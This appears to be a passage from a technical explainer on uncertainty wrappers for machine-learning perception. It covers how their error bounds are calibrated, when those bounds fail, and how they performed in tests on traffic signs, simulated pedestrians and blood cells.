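When several defects occur together, the order in which the program adds them matters. It adds dirt on the sign first, then darkness, then steam on the lens. At night a sign reflects the car's headlights, but less where it is dirty, so the program passes information about the dirt from one step to the next.

Groß and colleagues created 28 versions of each calibration series in this way, which turned 392 series into 10,976. The versions cover more weather conditions but show only the signs in the original 392 series.

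### What augmentation assumes about realism

Bounds from augmented images hold in real driving only if an artificial defect causes about as many errors as the real one. If a model misreads 8% of signs in artificial rain but 12% in real rain, the bound for the rain leaf will settle near 8%, and adding more artificial images will make the estimate more precise without correcting it. In 2019, Jöckel and Kläs still had to find out, for example, which strength of the rain effect corresponds to 4 mm of rainfall, and they left the comparison with natural defects to future work.

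Groß and colleagues believe their results carry over to natural images, because the augmentations are highly realistic and other studies found improvements of similar size. Those studies combined the results of several neural networks or data from several kinds of sensor, and they do not show that the error rate in a particular rain leaf is right.

A developer who adds fog to an image cannot assume that a network will process it as fog. In *A-BDD* (2024), which tested other artificial effects, a weather classifier sorted 800 images for each version of an effect. For three versions of artificial rain, it labelled 180, 320 and 418 images as rainy, and 487, 389 and 317 as sunny. For one version of fog, it labelled only 5 images as foggy and 603 as sunny. The classifier may be at fault, and the Fraunhofer researchers used different effects. Hagn argues in a dissertation on the gap between synthetic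 and real images that developers have to understand this gap before they can generate images suitable for validation. The most direct check for a wrapper would be to photograph signs in real rain and compare the error rates.

Generative AI could reduce the work of drawing defects, but it gives developers less control over the result. Jöckel and Seifert asked ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, to reproduce the Fraunhofer program's effects. The model's rain and haze looked acceptable. For night scenes, it darkened the sign along with the background, although headlights would make the sign brighter. When they asked for darkness, dirt and steam together, it replaced the background with a grey gradient.

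The original photographs can also cause an error. Groß and colleagues started from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection whose images already vary in weather and light but have no labels for these conditions. A picture taken in real drizzle can therefore be recorded as dry in the calibration data.

### Scope checks by boundary and by statistical distance

Fixed boundaries are the simplest scope checks and suit limits that engineers can state in advance, such as a country or a maximum speed. For blood cells, Jöckel and colleagues suggest the patient's age and the usual range of marker intensities. A fixed boundary is easy to explain and works on a single input, but it covers only changes that somebody anticipated. For example, a car whose new camera produces paler colours still passes the GPS and speed checks.

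A method called SafeML can detect some of these other changes. As Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) explains, it compares the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data. One of its measures is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. Let F(x) be the share of images in which some property, such as brightness, is at or below the value x. The distance is the largest gap between the two curves:

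D = maxₓ |F_train(x) − F_live(x)|

If half of the training images but 90% of the recent ones are at or below a certain brightness, D is at least 0.4. Calculating D does not require the correct answers, which a car on the road does not have. The original SafeML compares the distance with a threshold and either accepts or rejects the model's outputs.

SafeML also misses some changes. If the authorities change the meaning of a sign without changing its design, the images stay the same and so does the distance SafeML measures. A single new sign among many familiar ones barely changes the distribution. SafeML can therefore supplement fixed boundaries but not replace them.

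### The Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate

The wrapper's formula requires a probability rather than an "accept" or "reject" verdict, so Farhad and colleagues extended SafeML to produce a value between 0 and 1, the Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate (SCUE). They developed it on the same traffic-sign benchmark.

Raw pixels separated normal from corrupted images only weakly, so the researchers passed each image through the traffic-sign network and took 100 values from its last layer. Principal component analysis, a method that condenses many related values into a few, reduced these to 11 while keeping at least 85% of the variation. Taking values from the last layer requires access to the network's internals, so SCUE in this form does not treat the wrapped model as a pure black box.

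The method needs a window of several images because a single image has no distribution. Farhad and colleagues tested how many images it takes for a distance to reliably separate correctly classified images from misclassified ones, and chose 50. They then built calibration batches of this size from images with artificial fog and frost, mixing correct and incorrect classifications in every proportion. For example, a batch with 20% errors contains 40 correctly classified images and 10 misclassified ones.

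For each batch they calculated the distance *d* from the training data and compared it with the share of errors. With most distance measures, a quadratic curve described the relationship well:

SCUE(d) = ad² + bd + c

The estimate is 0 for distances below the smallest in the calibration batches and 1 for distances above the largest. During operation, the system collects 50 images, calculates the distance for each of the 11 values, averages these distances and reads the estimate from the curve.

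The window causes two problems on the road. In the benchmark, an approach to one sign consists of about 30 images, so 50 consecutive images would show roughly two signs. The training data contain 43 types of sign, so these two can differ strongly from the training mixture even on an ordinary German road. The estimate also rises late when a car leaves the scope, because most of the window still consists of familiar images at first.

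### How well did the estimate work?

Farhad and colleagues tested SCUE on separate images with three combinations of corruption. One was the combination from calibration, one shared only the frost, and one consisted entirely of blur. The system rejected a batch if SCUE exceeded 0.5, and a rejection was correct if the model had misclassified more than half of the images. With the Cramér-von Mises distance, one of the six measures tested, the results were:

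| Corruption in the test | Bad batches rejected | Bad batches missed | Good batches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost and fog, as in calibration | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Frost and snow | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Two kinds of blur | 8 | 0 | 7 |

The estimate still detected the bad batches when the corruption was new, but it also raised more false alarms. With only eight bad batches per test, a difference of one or two could be due to chance. The published counts for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance look better in the first test, with 11 correct rejections and no false alarms. But they imply 12 bad batches instead of 8, so they may contain an error.

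The test also does not show whether SCUE is accurate at the low values that matter for a wrapper. The example calculation for the dry German road assumed a scope uncertainty of 0.5%, a hundred times lower than the threshold in this test. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* gives scores for ten batches of ordinary traffic signs. Seven scored zero, but one scored 0.112. Using that value as u_scope would raise the bound for the dry road from 1.2% to about 12%.

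Images from outside the scope scored between 0.88 and 1.00 in the same demonstration, but they showed house numbers, which look nothing like traffic signs. A second, harder demonstration used a person detector trained on everyday photographs and treated street scenes from another collection as outside the scope. The street scenes scored between 0.43 and 0.47, compared with 0.01 to 0.15 for the familiar photographs. If the score were the probability of being outside the scope, every batch of street scenes should have scored close to 1.

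The low scores are less surprising given how SCUE is calibrated. Its curve predicts the share of wrong outputs in a batch, but the wrapper's formula needs the probability that a case lies outside the scope. Fog on a German road is inside the scope, and the quality impact model already accounts for the errors it causes. SCUE would also rise in fog, so the combined bound would count those errors twice. The bound would then be too high, which is safer than too low but makes it less useful. A scope estimate for wrappers would have to be calibrated on cases labelled as inside or outside the scope, and engineers would still have to decide which outside cases to collect.

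### Factors that nobody recorded

Suppose that 2% of the signs in the leaf for good conditions have stickers on them, and that the wrapped model misreads 30% of these but only 0.1% of the others. The error rate of the leaf is then

0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.7%

With plenty of calibration data, the bound will be just above 0.7%. This is correct for the leaf as a whole but more than forty times too low for a sign with stickers. The wrapper cannot separate the two groups unless stickers, or something that accompanies them, are among its factors.

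Augmentation can make the problem worse, because if engineers start from clean images and do not add stickers, the calibration data contains no errors caused by stickers. The bound may then be close to 0.1%, whereas with real images those errors would at least raise the average. Jöckel and Kläs list both stickers and snow, but the nine defects that Groß and colleagues added include neither.

Some relevant factors are harder to see than a sticker. For one object detector examined in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), confidence matched accuracy less closely towards the edges of the image. In the blood-cell study, the wrapper marked the right cluster of cells in one donor's sample as uncertain but missed many of the risky cells in it. Jöckel and colleagues suspect that the chosen confidence level and the dependence between cells from the same donor contributed.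 An unmeasured difference between donors could have had the same effect.

Engineers can search for missing factors by examining the errors in the leaves with the lowest bounds. If many of the misread signs have stickers, stickers are a candidate factor. Experts can also review the tree for missing conditions, and a hazard analysis can supply others. Factors based on the model's recent outputs offer some protection against causes that nobody has identified, because outputs often change from one image to the next when the model is unreliable. These factors don't help when the cause produces the same error every time, such as a sticker that makes a "50" look like an "80" in every image.

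### When a factor is measured wrongly

Rain sensors and rain-detecting networks make mistakes too. In the invented test set, the model misreads 20 of 9,000 signs in clear weather and 80 of 1,000 in heavy rain. Suppose a detector misses the rain in a quarter of the rainy images, and the model misreads these as often as the other rainy images. The "no rain" leaf then receives 9,250 images with 40 errors, which raises its error rate from 0.22% to 0.43%.

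The bound still holds if engineers calibrate with the detector's readings, because the leaf then covers cases where the detector reports no rain, and the 40 errors include those from rain it missed. If they calibrated with the true weather but used the detector on the road, the bound would be based on 0.22%, about half the actual error rate. Jöckel and Kläs avoid this by simulating imperfect sensors, for instance by giving their artificial GPS positions a standard error of 8 metres.

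Gerber and colleagues took their factors from the simulator, so their bounds would not carry over directly to a real car, which would have to estimate a pedestrian's distance with some error. If the camera model missed the pedestrian, the car would need another sensor, such as radar, to detect that someone was there. Their smoothed trees would reduce the effect of small measurement errors near a threshold, but the trees tended to underestimate the error probability.

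Calibration with realistic readings also assumes that the sensor keeps working as it did during calibration. If it breaks and always reports dry weather, all 10,000 cases reach the "no rain" leaf, and the error rate there is 1% instead of 0.43%. Comparing the sensor with a second source, such as an image-based rain detector, can reveal the fault. The wrapper can then ignore the rain reading and use the highest bound among the leaves that fit the remaining factors. In this example, that bound is above 8%, even on a dry day.

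## What does the bound guarantee, and when does it fail?

A broken rain sensor makes the "no rain" bound too low because the cases that reach the leaf no longer resemble those used in calibration. Some other changes have the same effect and others do no harm, depending on what the bound guarantees.

### The exact guarantee

As before, u is the true error probability in a leaf, and U is the upper bound that engineers calculate from the calibration cases. If those cases are independent, represent the situations in which the car will use the leaf, and played no part in building the tree, then

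P(U ≥ u) ≥ CL

The probability is over draws of the calibration sample. At a confidence level of 99.9%, at most one calibration sample in a thousand gives a bound that is too low.

In practice, engineers draw one sample and install the resulting bounds in every car. If that sample has too few errors by chance, the bound is too low in every car until someone recalibrates the wrapper. But the bound is much less likely to be far too low than slightly too low. After 1,000 error-free cases, the bound is 0.69%. If the true error probability were 1%, only about one sample in 23,000 would be free of errors, and at 2%, about one in 600 million.

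The 99.9% is also not the probability that this particular bound is correct. To calculate that, engineers would have to state beforehand how plausible they think each possible error rate is.

### Group risk and individual risk

The bound applies to the average error rate of a leaf, and two inputs in the same leaf can have very different risks. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, give an example with known probabilities. They simulate a car that brakes automatically for an obstacle, using an artificial detector. At a distance of x metres, it detects the obstacle with probability

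p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp((x − 35)/10))

The detector misses the obstacle in 38% of cases at 30 metres and in 62% at 40 metres. If a leaf covers this range evenly, its average error rate is 50%. A bound slightly above 50% is correct for the leaf, but it overstates the risk at 30 metres and understates it at 40.

The average also covers all cars, not just one driver's. If a branch hides part of a sign on someone's way to work, the model may misread that sign every morning. A leaf bound of 0.7% can still be correct, because the other cars whose inputs fall in that leaf mostly pass unobstructed signs.

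Smaller leaves reduce these differences but contain fewer calibration cases, which raises their bounds. Cleaveland and colleagues add a margin instead. They fit a curve that predicts the detection probability from the distance, find its highest and lowest values within a group, and extend the group's confidence interval on each side by the difference between those values. In the example, the difference is about 24 percentage points, so the upper bound on the miss rate rises from just over 50% to about 75%. This is safe but well above the 62% needed to cover the worst position.

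They also tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator with YOLO11, an existing object detector. From 181,000 detection results, they predicted a range for the car's probability of stopping in time. The car crashed in 330 of 500 test runs. With the added margin, the predicted range agreed with this result for every group width they tried. Without it, the range agreed only when the groups were narrow. The margin depends on how well the fitted curve describes the detector, and it covers only differences visible in the recorded data. It would not help with the branch if nobody recorded which signs were partly hidden.

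Other statistical methods share this limitation. One is conformal prediction, which gives a set containing the correct answer with a stated probability (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023, *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*). In its basic form, it guarantees that probability only on average.

### Calibration data that represent operation

The error rate in a rain leaf can vary considerably with its mixture of showers and cloudbursts. Suppose the model is wrong 3% of the time in showers and 15% of the time in cloudbursts. If cloudbursts make up a tenth of the calibration cases, the leaf's error rate is 4.2%. In a region where they make up half, it is 9%. Collecting more calibration data with the original mixture would only move the bound closer to 4.2%.

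A change in how often the car uses each leaf does not invalidate the bounds. If a car moves from a dry region to a wet one with the same mixture of showers and cloudbursts, it will make more errors overall because it uses the rain leaf more often, but each leaf's bound will remain correct.

Kläs lists several ways to draw a representative sample, including stratified sampling, in which engineers draw a set number of cases from each known subgroup. They can then weight the subgroups by how often they occur on the road. If they do not know the future mixture, they can calculate separate bounds for showers and cloudbursts and use the higher one for the whole leaf. If both bounds are correct, the higher one is correct for any mixture. However, the bound is then more than 15% even in a light shower.

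All 100 donors in the blood-cell study were healthy, although Jöckel and colleagues explain that doctors use the cell counts to look for immune disorders. A patient with such a disorder may have unusual cells or unusual proportions of them, so the published bounds apply only to blood like the donors'. A hospital would need calibration samples from patients before relying on the bounds for diagnosis.

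### Independent cases and the traffic-sign study

The binomial formula assumes that calibration cases are independent. Ten images of the same sign violate this assumption, because a model that misreads a faded sign in one image will probably misread it in the next.

In their traffic-sign study, Groß and colleagues write that errors within a series depend strongly on each other, because the surroundings change slowly or not at all. They therefore criticise a method that multiplies the error probabilities of successive images. But they describe no adjustment for this dependence when they calibrate the leaves.

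Their calibration set had 109,760 images of only 392 signs, because each sign appeared in 28 altered versions of 10 images. In the extreme case, the model would get all 280 images of a sign right or all of them wrong. The set would then contain only 392 independent pieces of evidence. Even if the model made no errors at all, the lowest possible bound at 99.9% confidence would be

U = 1 − 0.001^(1/392) ≈ 1.7%

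The study reports a bound of 0.72% for its best leaf. This comparison is a limiting case. The real dependence between images is weaker, because the 28 versions differ in weather and other defects, and the model makes fewer errors as the sign gets larger in the image. The effective number of cases is between 392 and the roughly 72,000 images in the leaf.

Survey statisticians have a method for such data, since people in the same household or town also tend to resemble each other. Franco et al. (2014) describe the design effect D, which compares the actual variance of an observed rate p̂ with the variance it would have if all n cases were independent:

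D = Var(p̂) / [p̂(1 − p̂)/n]

Dividing n by D gives the effective sample size, which replaces n in the formula for the bound. The number of errors shrinks in proportion, so the observed error rate stays the same. For groups of m cases each, a common approximation is

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of two cases from the same group.

With 72,000 independent images, a bound of 0.72% corresponds to an observed error rate of about 0.62%. If the images in the leaf came evenly from all 392 signs, each sign would contribute about 185. The bound would then depend on the correlation as follows:

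| Assumed correlation within a sign | Effective number of cases | Upper bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72,000 | 0.72% |
| 0.01 | 25,500 | 0.79% |
| 0.1 | 3,700 | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 1,300 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 392 | 3.0% |

The last row is higher than 1.7% because it includes the model's errors. The correlations are assumptions, but anyone with the calibration data could estimate the actual correlation from how much the error rate varies between signs. The study's test on 392 other signs found no overconfidence, so the 0.72% may well be a true upper bound. But one test cannot confirm a 99.9% confidence level, and the calculation supports that level only if the images are independent.

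Small leaves are more vulnerable to this problem. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 images per leaf, but a single sign supplies up to 280. A leaf could meet the requirement with images of just one sign, which would provide little evidence about other signs. Requiring a minimum number of different signs per leaf would be better.

The blood-cell study has the same structure on a larger scale, with 2,294,156 calibration events from 33 blood samples. If all events from one donor were right or wrong together, the lowest possible bound at 99% confidence would be 13%. That case is far from reality, since the lymphocyte model misclassifies fewer than 0.5% of events. But a bound meant for new donors depends on how much donors differ, which can only be estimated from these 33 people, however many events each one provides.

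### Bounds for dependent cases

The simplest remedy is to keep one randomly chosen image per sign in each leaf and discard the rest. The ordinary formula then applies, provided the signs are a representative sample. A bound of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence then requires at least 956 different signs, and the model must read all of them correctly.

Engineers who want to keep all the images can use a modified Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the effective sample size and accounts for uncertainty in the estimated design effect. According to Franco et al., Korn and Graubard compared four intervals for survey data in 1998 and recommended this one. The method is well established outside machine learning. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* describes an implementation in statistical software, and CDC's *Reliability of Estimates*, guidance for users of a national US health survey, lists the design effect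 and effective sample size among its measures of reliability.

The modified interval is an approximation, and it cannot be computed directly for leaves with no errors, which interest a safety engineer most. In such a leaf, both the estimated variance and p̂(1 − p̂) are zero, so the design effect is zero divided by zero. Engineers then have to use a design effect from other leaves or go back to using one image per sign.

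An error-free record can be especially misleading when errors come in runs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, note that a sudden change in driving conditions can cause an autonomous vehicle to make several mistakes in a row. Their model has two unknowns, the probability X that any given test fails and the probability Λ that a test fails if the previous test failed. If the tests are independent, Λ equals X.

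In an invented example, a model is wrong on 1% of images, and each error has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so errors come in runs of ten on average. A sequence of 1,000 images then has a 36% chance of containing no errors, compared with 0.004% if errors were independent. From an error-free sequence, engineers who assumed independence would calculate an upper bound of 0.69% at 99.9% confidence, which is below the true error probability. Their bound would be too low in more than a third of samples, instead of the 0.1% that 99.9% confidence allows.

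Salako and Zhao's method does not require the strength of the dependence to be known. An assessor states a few beliefs, such as how likely failures are to cluster, and the method finds the lowest confidence in the system consistent with those beliefs and the test results. They find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, but in other scenarios a record without failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. One plausible reason is that isolated failures are evidence against long runs of failures, while a failure-free record does not rule such runs out. Unlike the binomial bound, the method requires the assessor to justify the initial beliefs.

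### A tree fixed before calibration

Engineers have to settle the tree, the quality factors and the wrapped model before they count the errors in the calibration data. They can break this rule even if they grow the tree on other data. For example, a team might calibrate ten versions of a wrapper and keep the one with the lowest bound for dry roads. Each bound has a confidence level of 99.9%, but the chance that at least one of the ten is too low can be as high as 1%. Choosing the lowest bound also makes the team more likely to pick one that is too low.

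The team can avoid the problem by comparing the versions on other data and using the calibration data only for the final one. If it has already compared all ten on the calibration data, it can calculate each bound at 99.99% confidence. The chance that any of the ten bounds is too low is then at most 0.1%, whichever version the team keeps. For a leaf with 1,000 error-free cases, the higher confidence level raises the bound from 0.69% to 0.92%.

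A software update can also invalidate the bounds. If the manufacturer installs a new traffic-sign model, the old error counts describe a model that the car no longer uses. The new model may be better on average but worse in one leaf. Engineers can run the old calibration images through the new model and recount the errors without labelling new images, but only if nobody used the old ones to train or select the new model.

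### When all the bounds have to hold

A confidence level of 99.9% applies to one leaf that somebody has picked in advance. A tree with 50 leaves has 50 chances of a misleading sample. The probability that at least one bound is too low is no greater than the sum of the individual probabilities, so

P(all 50 bounds hold) ≥ 1 − 50 × 0.001 = 95%

This result, the union bound, does not require the leaves to be independent. For a tree with 256 leaves, the maximum for eight levels of splits, it guarantees only 74%.

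The difference matters if a car uses the camera's output only in the leaf with the lowest bound. If all 50 leaves have the same true error probability, the lowest bound belongs to the leaf whose sample happened to be the most favourable. If any bound is too low, this one is, so the chance that the car relies on a false bound can be close to 5% instead of 0.1%. Groß and colleagues describe a similar effect in systems that choose the lowest of several uncertainty estimates for successive images, because this choice favours estimates that are too low.

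The solution is to divide the permitted probability of failure among the leaves. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, do this for outputs grouped by the network's confidence score, using a Clopper-Pearson interval for each group. Cleaveland and colleagues use the same division. For 99.9% confidence that the bounds on all 50 leaves hold, each bound needs 99.998% confidence. This moderately raises the bound for a leaf with 1,000 error-free cases, from 0.69% to 1.1%.

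### Drift, unknown conditions and manipulated signs

All these calculations assume that the world stays as it was when engineers collected the calibration data. When it changes, the worst-case assumption of Kläs and Sembach, that every output outside the scope is wrong, offers some protection. How much depends on the change:

| Change | Is the leaf bound still correct? | Does the worst-case assumption cover the change? |
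|---|---|---|
| More rain of the same kind | yes | not needed |
| More cloudbursts within the rain leaf | may be too low | no, because cloudbursts are inside the scope |
| Car enters another country | no longer applies | yes, because the GPS check fails and the bound becomes 100% |
| New sign designs on German roads | does not cover them | only if u_scope includes them |
| Signs altered to mislead the model | does not cover deliberate attacks | only if the scope excludes them and u_scope includes them |

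The assumption sets the error probability outside the scope but does not help the wrapper detect when it has left the scope. For the dry German road, experts estimated that 0.5% of cases were outside the scope, which gave a combined bound of 1.2%. If new sign designs later make up 2% of cases and the model misreads all of them, the true error probability is at least 2%. Raising the out-of-scope estimate to 2% would give a bound of 2.7%, but someone would first have to notice the new signs.

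Kläs considers such drift unavoidable in the long run because test data always come from the past. He distinguishes methods that detect drift from methods that adapt the model, for instance by retraining it or combining models trained on data from different periods. Fraunhofer IESE recommends tracking performance continuously so that developers can retrain or adjust the model early.

Measuring performance requires correct answers, so a manufacturer could ask people to label a random sample of recent images. It could then check 1,000 new independent cases from a leaf whose bound is 0.69% and raise an alarm if it finds 17 or more errors. If the bound is still correct, a false alarm will occur in fewer than one in a thousand checks. If drift has raised the error rate to 3%, the check will almost certainly detect the change, but at 1.5% it will do so only about a third of the time. Detecting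 small changes therefore requires larger samples or many months of data.

Recalibration restores the guarantee for the new conditions, but each recalibration adds another chance that the sample is misleading. Calibrating 50 leaves once a year for ten years produces 500 bounds. For 95% confidence that all 500 are correct for the conditions they were calibrated for, each bound needs a confidence level of 99.99%.

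Unknown conditions matter less if they are missing from the calibration data only by chance. Suppose one sign in 2,000 has a kind of damage that nobody has thought of, and the model always misreads such signs. A sample of 1,000 cases has a 61% chance of containing none of them. But this damage adds only 0.05 percentage points to the leaf's error rate, and the bound of 0.69% after 1,000 error-free cases allows for rare causes that the sample missed by chance. The bound does not cover causes that the sample could never have contained, such as damage that the image-augmentation program cannot produce. For boundaries that nobody considered in advance, Kläs suggests novelty detection, which looks for inputs unlike those seen in development.

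The bound also fails when an attacker chooses the input, because the statistics assume that inputs are drawn at random. Park and colleagues state that their method cannot handle adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause an error. An attacker could put a pattern on a speed-limit sign beside a dry German road so that the model misreads it every time. The wrapper would still report a bound of 1.2%, because the rain sensor reading, GPS position and speed would all be normal.

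If experts excluded altered signs from the scope and estimated that they make up 0.01% of cases, the bound would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points. The new bound could be correct as an average over all cars, but cars passing the altered sign would still get no warning. The estimate could also become outdated as soon as instructions for the attack spread. A digital map of speed limits would offer better protection at that sign, because a sticker does not change the map.

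## How well have wrappers performed in tests?

Testing a wrapper means comparing the probabilities it outputs with the errors the wrapped model makes. The wrapper's developers have done this for pedestrians in a driving simulator, traffic signs and blood cells. In each case they used the Brier score, which combines several properties that are not equally important for safety.

### The Brier score and its parts

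Brier introduced the score in 1950 for weather forecasts. For N outputs with stated error probabilities uᵢ, let yᵢ be 1 if output i is wrong and 0 if it is correct. The score is the mean squared difference:

BS = (1/N) Σᵢ (uᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. A score of zero would require a wrapper that states 100% for every wrong output and 0% for every correct one.

As an invented example, a wrapper sorts 100 test images into two leaves:

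| Leaf | Images | Errors | Observed error rate | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 80 | 4 | 5% | 10% |
| Rain | 20 | 10 | 50% | 30% |

A correct output in dry weather contributes (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, and a wrong one contributes (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. In rain the contributions are 0.09 and 0.49. The score is therefore

BS = (76 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 + 10 × 0.09 + 10 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.098

In 1973 Murphy showed how to split this number into three parts:

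BS = variance − resolution + unreliability

Let p be the overall error rate. Each leaf g contains a share w_g of the cases and has an observed error rate p_g and a stated probability u_g. Then

variance = p(1 − p)

resolution = Σ w_g (p_g − p)²

unreliability = Σ w_g (u_g − p_g)²

In the example, p is 14%. The variance is 0.1204, the resolution 0.0324 and the unreliability 0.0100, which again gives 0.098.

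Variance depends only on how often the wrapped model is wrong. It is also the score of a wrapper that states the overall error rate for every output, so a wrapper that scores above the variance is less informative than the overall rate alone. Resolution measures how far the leaves' error rates are from the overall rate. Unreliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed error rates, and its square root is a typical gap, here 10 percentage points.

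The wrapper papers report unspecificity, which is variance minus resolution, so that lower is better for every part. In the example it is 0.0880, the score the wrapper would have if it stated exactly 5% and 50%. Unspecificity also equals half the weighted Gini index, so CART reduces it on the training cases with every split.

Overconfidence is the part of unreliability that comes from leaves where the stated probability is too low. In the example, the rain leaf contributes 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.008 of overconfidence. The other 0.002 of unreliability comes from the dry leaf, where the stated probability is too high.

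A wrapper outputs upper bounds, so it overestimates risk by design and its unreliability cannot be zero. The Brier score penalises this overestimation as heavily as it penalises overconfidence. It also measures gaps in absolute terms. If a wrapper outputs 0.1% where the error rate is 0.7%, the squared gap is only 0.000036, although the actual rate is seven times the bound. The overconfidence figure can therefore be very small even if the bounds are seriously wrong in the leaves where they are lowest.

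### Which step improves which part?

Kläs and Jöckel used the split in 2020 to examine the steps of building a wrapper. Their example was pedestrian detection with YOLOv3 on images from the CARLA simulator. They found that each step acts on a different part of the score:

| Step | Effect |
|---|---|
| Checking the scope | lower variance |
| Sorting cases into leaves | higher resolution |
| Calibrating on fresh data | lower unreliability |
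| Using confidence limits | overconfidence less likely |

A scope check lowers the variance by removing difficult cases. Suppose a model is wrong in 20% of cases inside the scope and 60% of cases outside it, and a tenth of all cases lie outside. The overall error rate is then 24% and the variance is 0.182. Removing the outside cases lowers the variance to 0.160, but the estimates for the remaining cases are no better than before.

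Confidence limits raise every stated error probability, including those that were already high enough, and the table does not show this drawback. The increase is small in a large leaf, but in a leaf with only 200 cases and no errors, the true error probability may be close to zero even though the bound is 3.4%.

### Pedestrians and softened trees

Gerber and colleagues also used YOLOv3 and CARLA when looking for a replacement for the abrupt jumps between leaves. They trained their trees on about 1.2 million cases and calibrated them at 99.99% confidence. The detector was wrong in 28% of cases, partly because they used its published weights without tuning it for the simulated town.

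The detector's errors had a variance of 0.203, and the ordinary tree had a Brier score of 0.122, so the tree's leaves accounted for about 40% of the variation. The typical gap between stated and observed error rates was 2.6 percentage points, almost all of it from stated rates that were too high.

The test conditions favoured the wrapper. Its quality factors were the simulator's exact values, and the calibration and test images came from the same simulator and weather records. The detector was also wrong so often that the tree had far more errors to learn from than a detector accurate enough for a safety function would provide.

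Gerber and colleagues compared this tree with three kinds of softer model, two of which they also tested in groups. A random forest averages the results of a collection of ordinary trees, each grown on a random resample of the training cases, with only a random selection of factors available at each split.

A fuzzy tree sends a case down two branches, with weights that change gradually. In one example, the distances 2.37, 15.14 and 24.42 metres define a split. A pedestrian at 2.37 metres belongs entirely to the near branch, and one at 15.14 metres to the middle branch. A pedestrian at 8.76 metres is halfway between them, so each branch gets half the weight. Later splits can divide these weights again.

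A soft tree uses an S-shaped curve instead of straight lines, and the algorithm learns its steepness from the data. With a very steep curve, the tree behaves almost like an ordinary one. "Bagged" soft trees are a group of soft trees whose estimates the program averages.

Softer boundaries make an estimate harder to explain. With an ordinary tree, an engineer can explain why a pedestrian received an estimate of 16% by following one path to one leaf. In a fuzzy or soft tree with h levels, up to 2ʰ leaves can contribute to the estimate, or 256 for eight levels. The computing effort grows in the same way, and using a group of trees multiplies both the number of leaves and the effort. Gerber and colleagues considered this acceptable for trees of about five to eight levels, except where very little computing time is available.

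| Method | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability | Overconfidence | Leaves behind one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.0007 | 0.0000007 | 1 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.006 | 0.113 | 0.059 | 1 per tree |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.013 | 0.123 | 0.076 | up to 2ʰ |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.138 | 0.004 | 0.134 | 0.086 | up to 2ʰ per tree |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.00001 | 0.162 | 0.107 | up to 2ʰ |
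| Bagged soft trees | 0.163 | 0.00001 | 0.163 | 0.108 | up to 2ʰ per tree |

Only the random forest scored better overall than the ordinary tree, and only slightly. All five alternatives had high overconfidence, which Gerber and colleagues interpret as a bias towards underestimating the error probability. They describe the choice as a trade-off and make no general recommendation.

However, the way the score is split may have produced much of this overconfidence. The split compares stated and observed error rates within groups of cases that have the same stated error probability. An ordinary tree gives thousands of cases the same probability, but a soft tree gives almost every case a different one, so a group may contain only one case, with an observed error rate of either 0% or 100%. Resolution then equals variance, unspecificity is zero and the entire Brier score counts as unreliability,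 even if every estimate is right. Every wrong output also counts as overconfidence unless its stated error probability was 100%.

The published numbers fit this explanation. The soft tree's unspecificity of 0.00001 is not believable, because it would mean that the tree could separate correct from wrong detections almost perfectly using only facts such as distance and weather. Replacing the tree's stated probabilities with the observed rates would then reduce its score from 0.162 to 0.00001.

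The table therefore does not establish whether the softened trees underestimate risk. To find out, researchers could collect all estimates in a range such as 20% to 25% and check whether the detector was wrong in more than a quarter of those cases. The overall Brier score does not depend on the grouping, and by that measure the fuzzy and soft trees did perform worse than the ordinary tree. The random forest did not perform worse, so the remaining arguments against it are that it is harder to read and that the binomial bound does not apply to its averages.

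Engineers can also exempt a factor from the softening. If they expect a real jump in the error rate, they can record the factor as a set of categories, which all the methods split sharply.

### Combining successive images of a sign

A car's camera captures the same sign many times as the car approaches, and Groß and colleagues tested whether a wrapper can use these repeated images. Their system stores the model's outputs for one sign in a buffer and reports the most frequent one. If there is a tie, it reports the most recent of the tied outputs. The system clears the buffer when the tracking software detects a different sign.

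In the test, each series consisted of ten images. The model misread 7.89% of single images. With majority voting, the error rate averaged 5.57% over the ten steps and was 3.69% at the tenth. Voting could not help at the first two steps, because a tie between two images is resolved in favor of the latest output. The error rate was still falling at the tenth image, so a longer series might reduce it further. Part of the decline is due to the sign growing larger in the image as the car approaches.

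The combined output needs its own error probability. Earlier researchers had proposed rules that calculate it from the uncertainties u₀, …, uₙ of the individual images. Suppose the model reads "50" in three images and the wrapper states uncertainties of 8%, 5% and 2%:

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | u₀ × u₁ × … × uₙ | 0.008% |
| Opportune | min(u₀, …, uₙ) | 2% |
| Worst case | max(u₀, …, uₙ) | 8% |

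The time-series wrapper replaces these rules with a second tree, grown and calibrated for the combined output. This tree uses the four extra factors described earlier, such as the share of outputs that agree with the majority. Calibration measures how often the majority vote was wrong, so it needs no assumption about how errors in successive images are related, but the confidence level of each leaf still requires independent cases.

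| Method | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image, ordinary wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.0651 | 0.0009 | 0.000007 |
| Vote, uncertainty of latest image | 0.0498 | 0.0487 | 0.0011 | 0.00004 |
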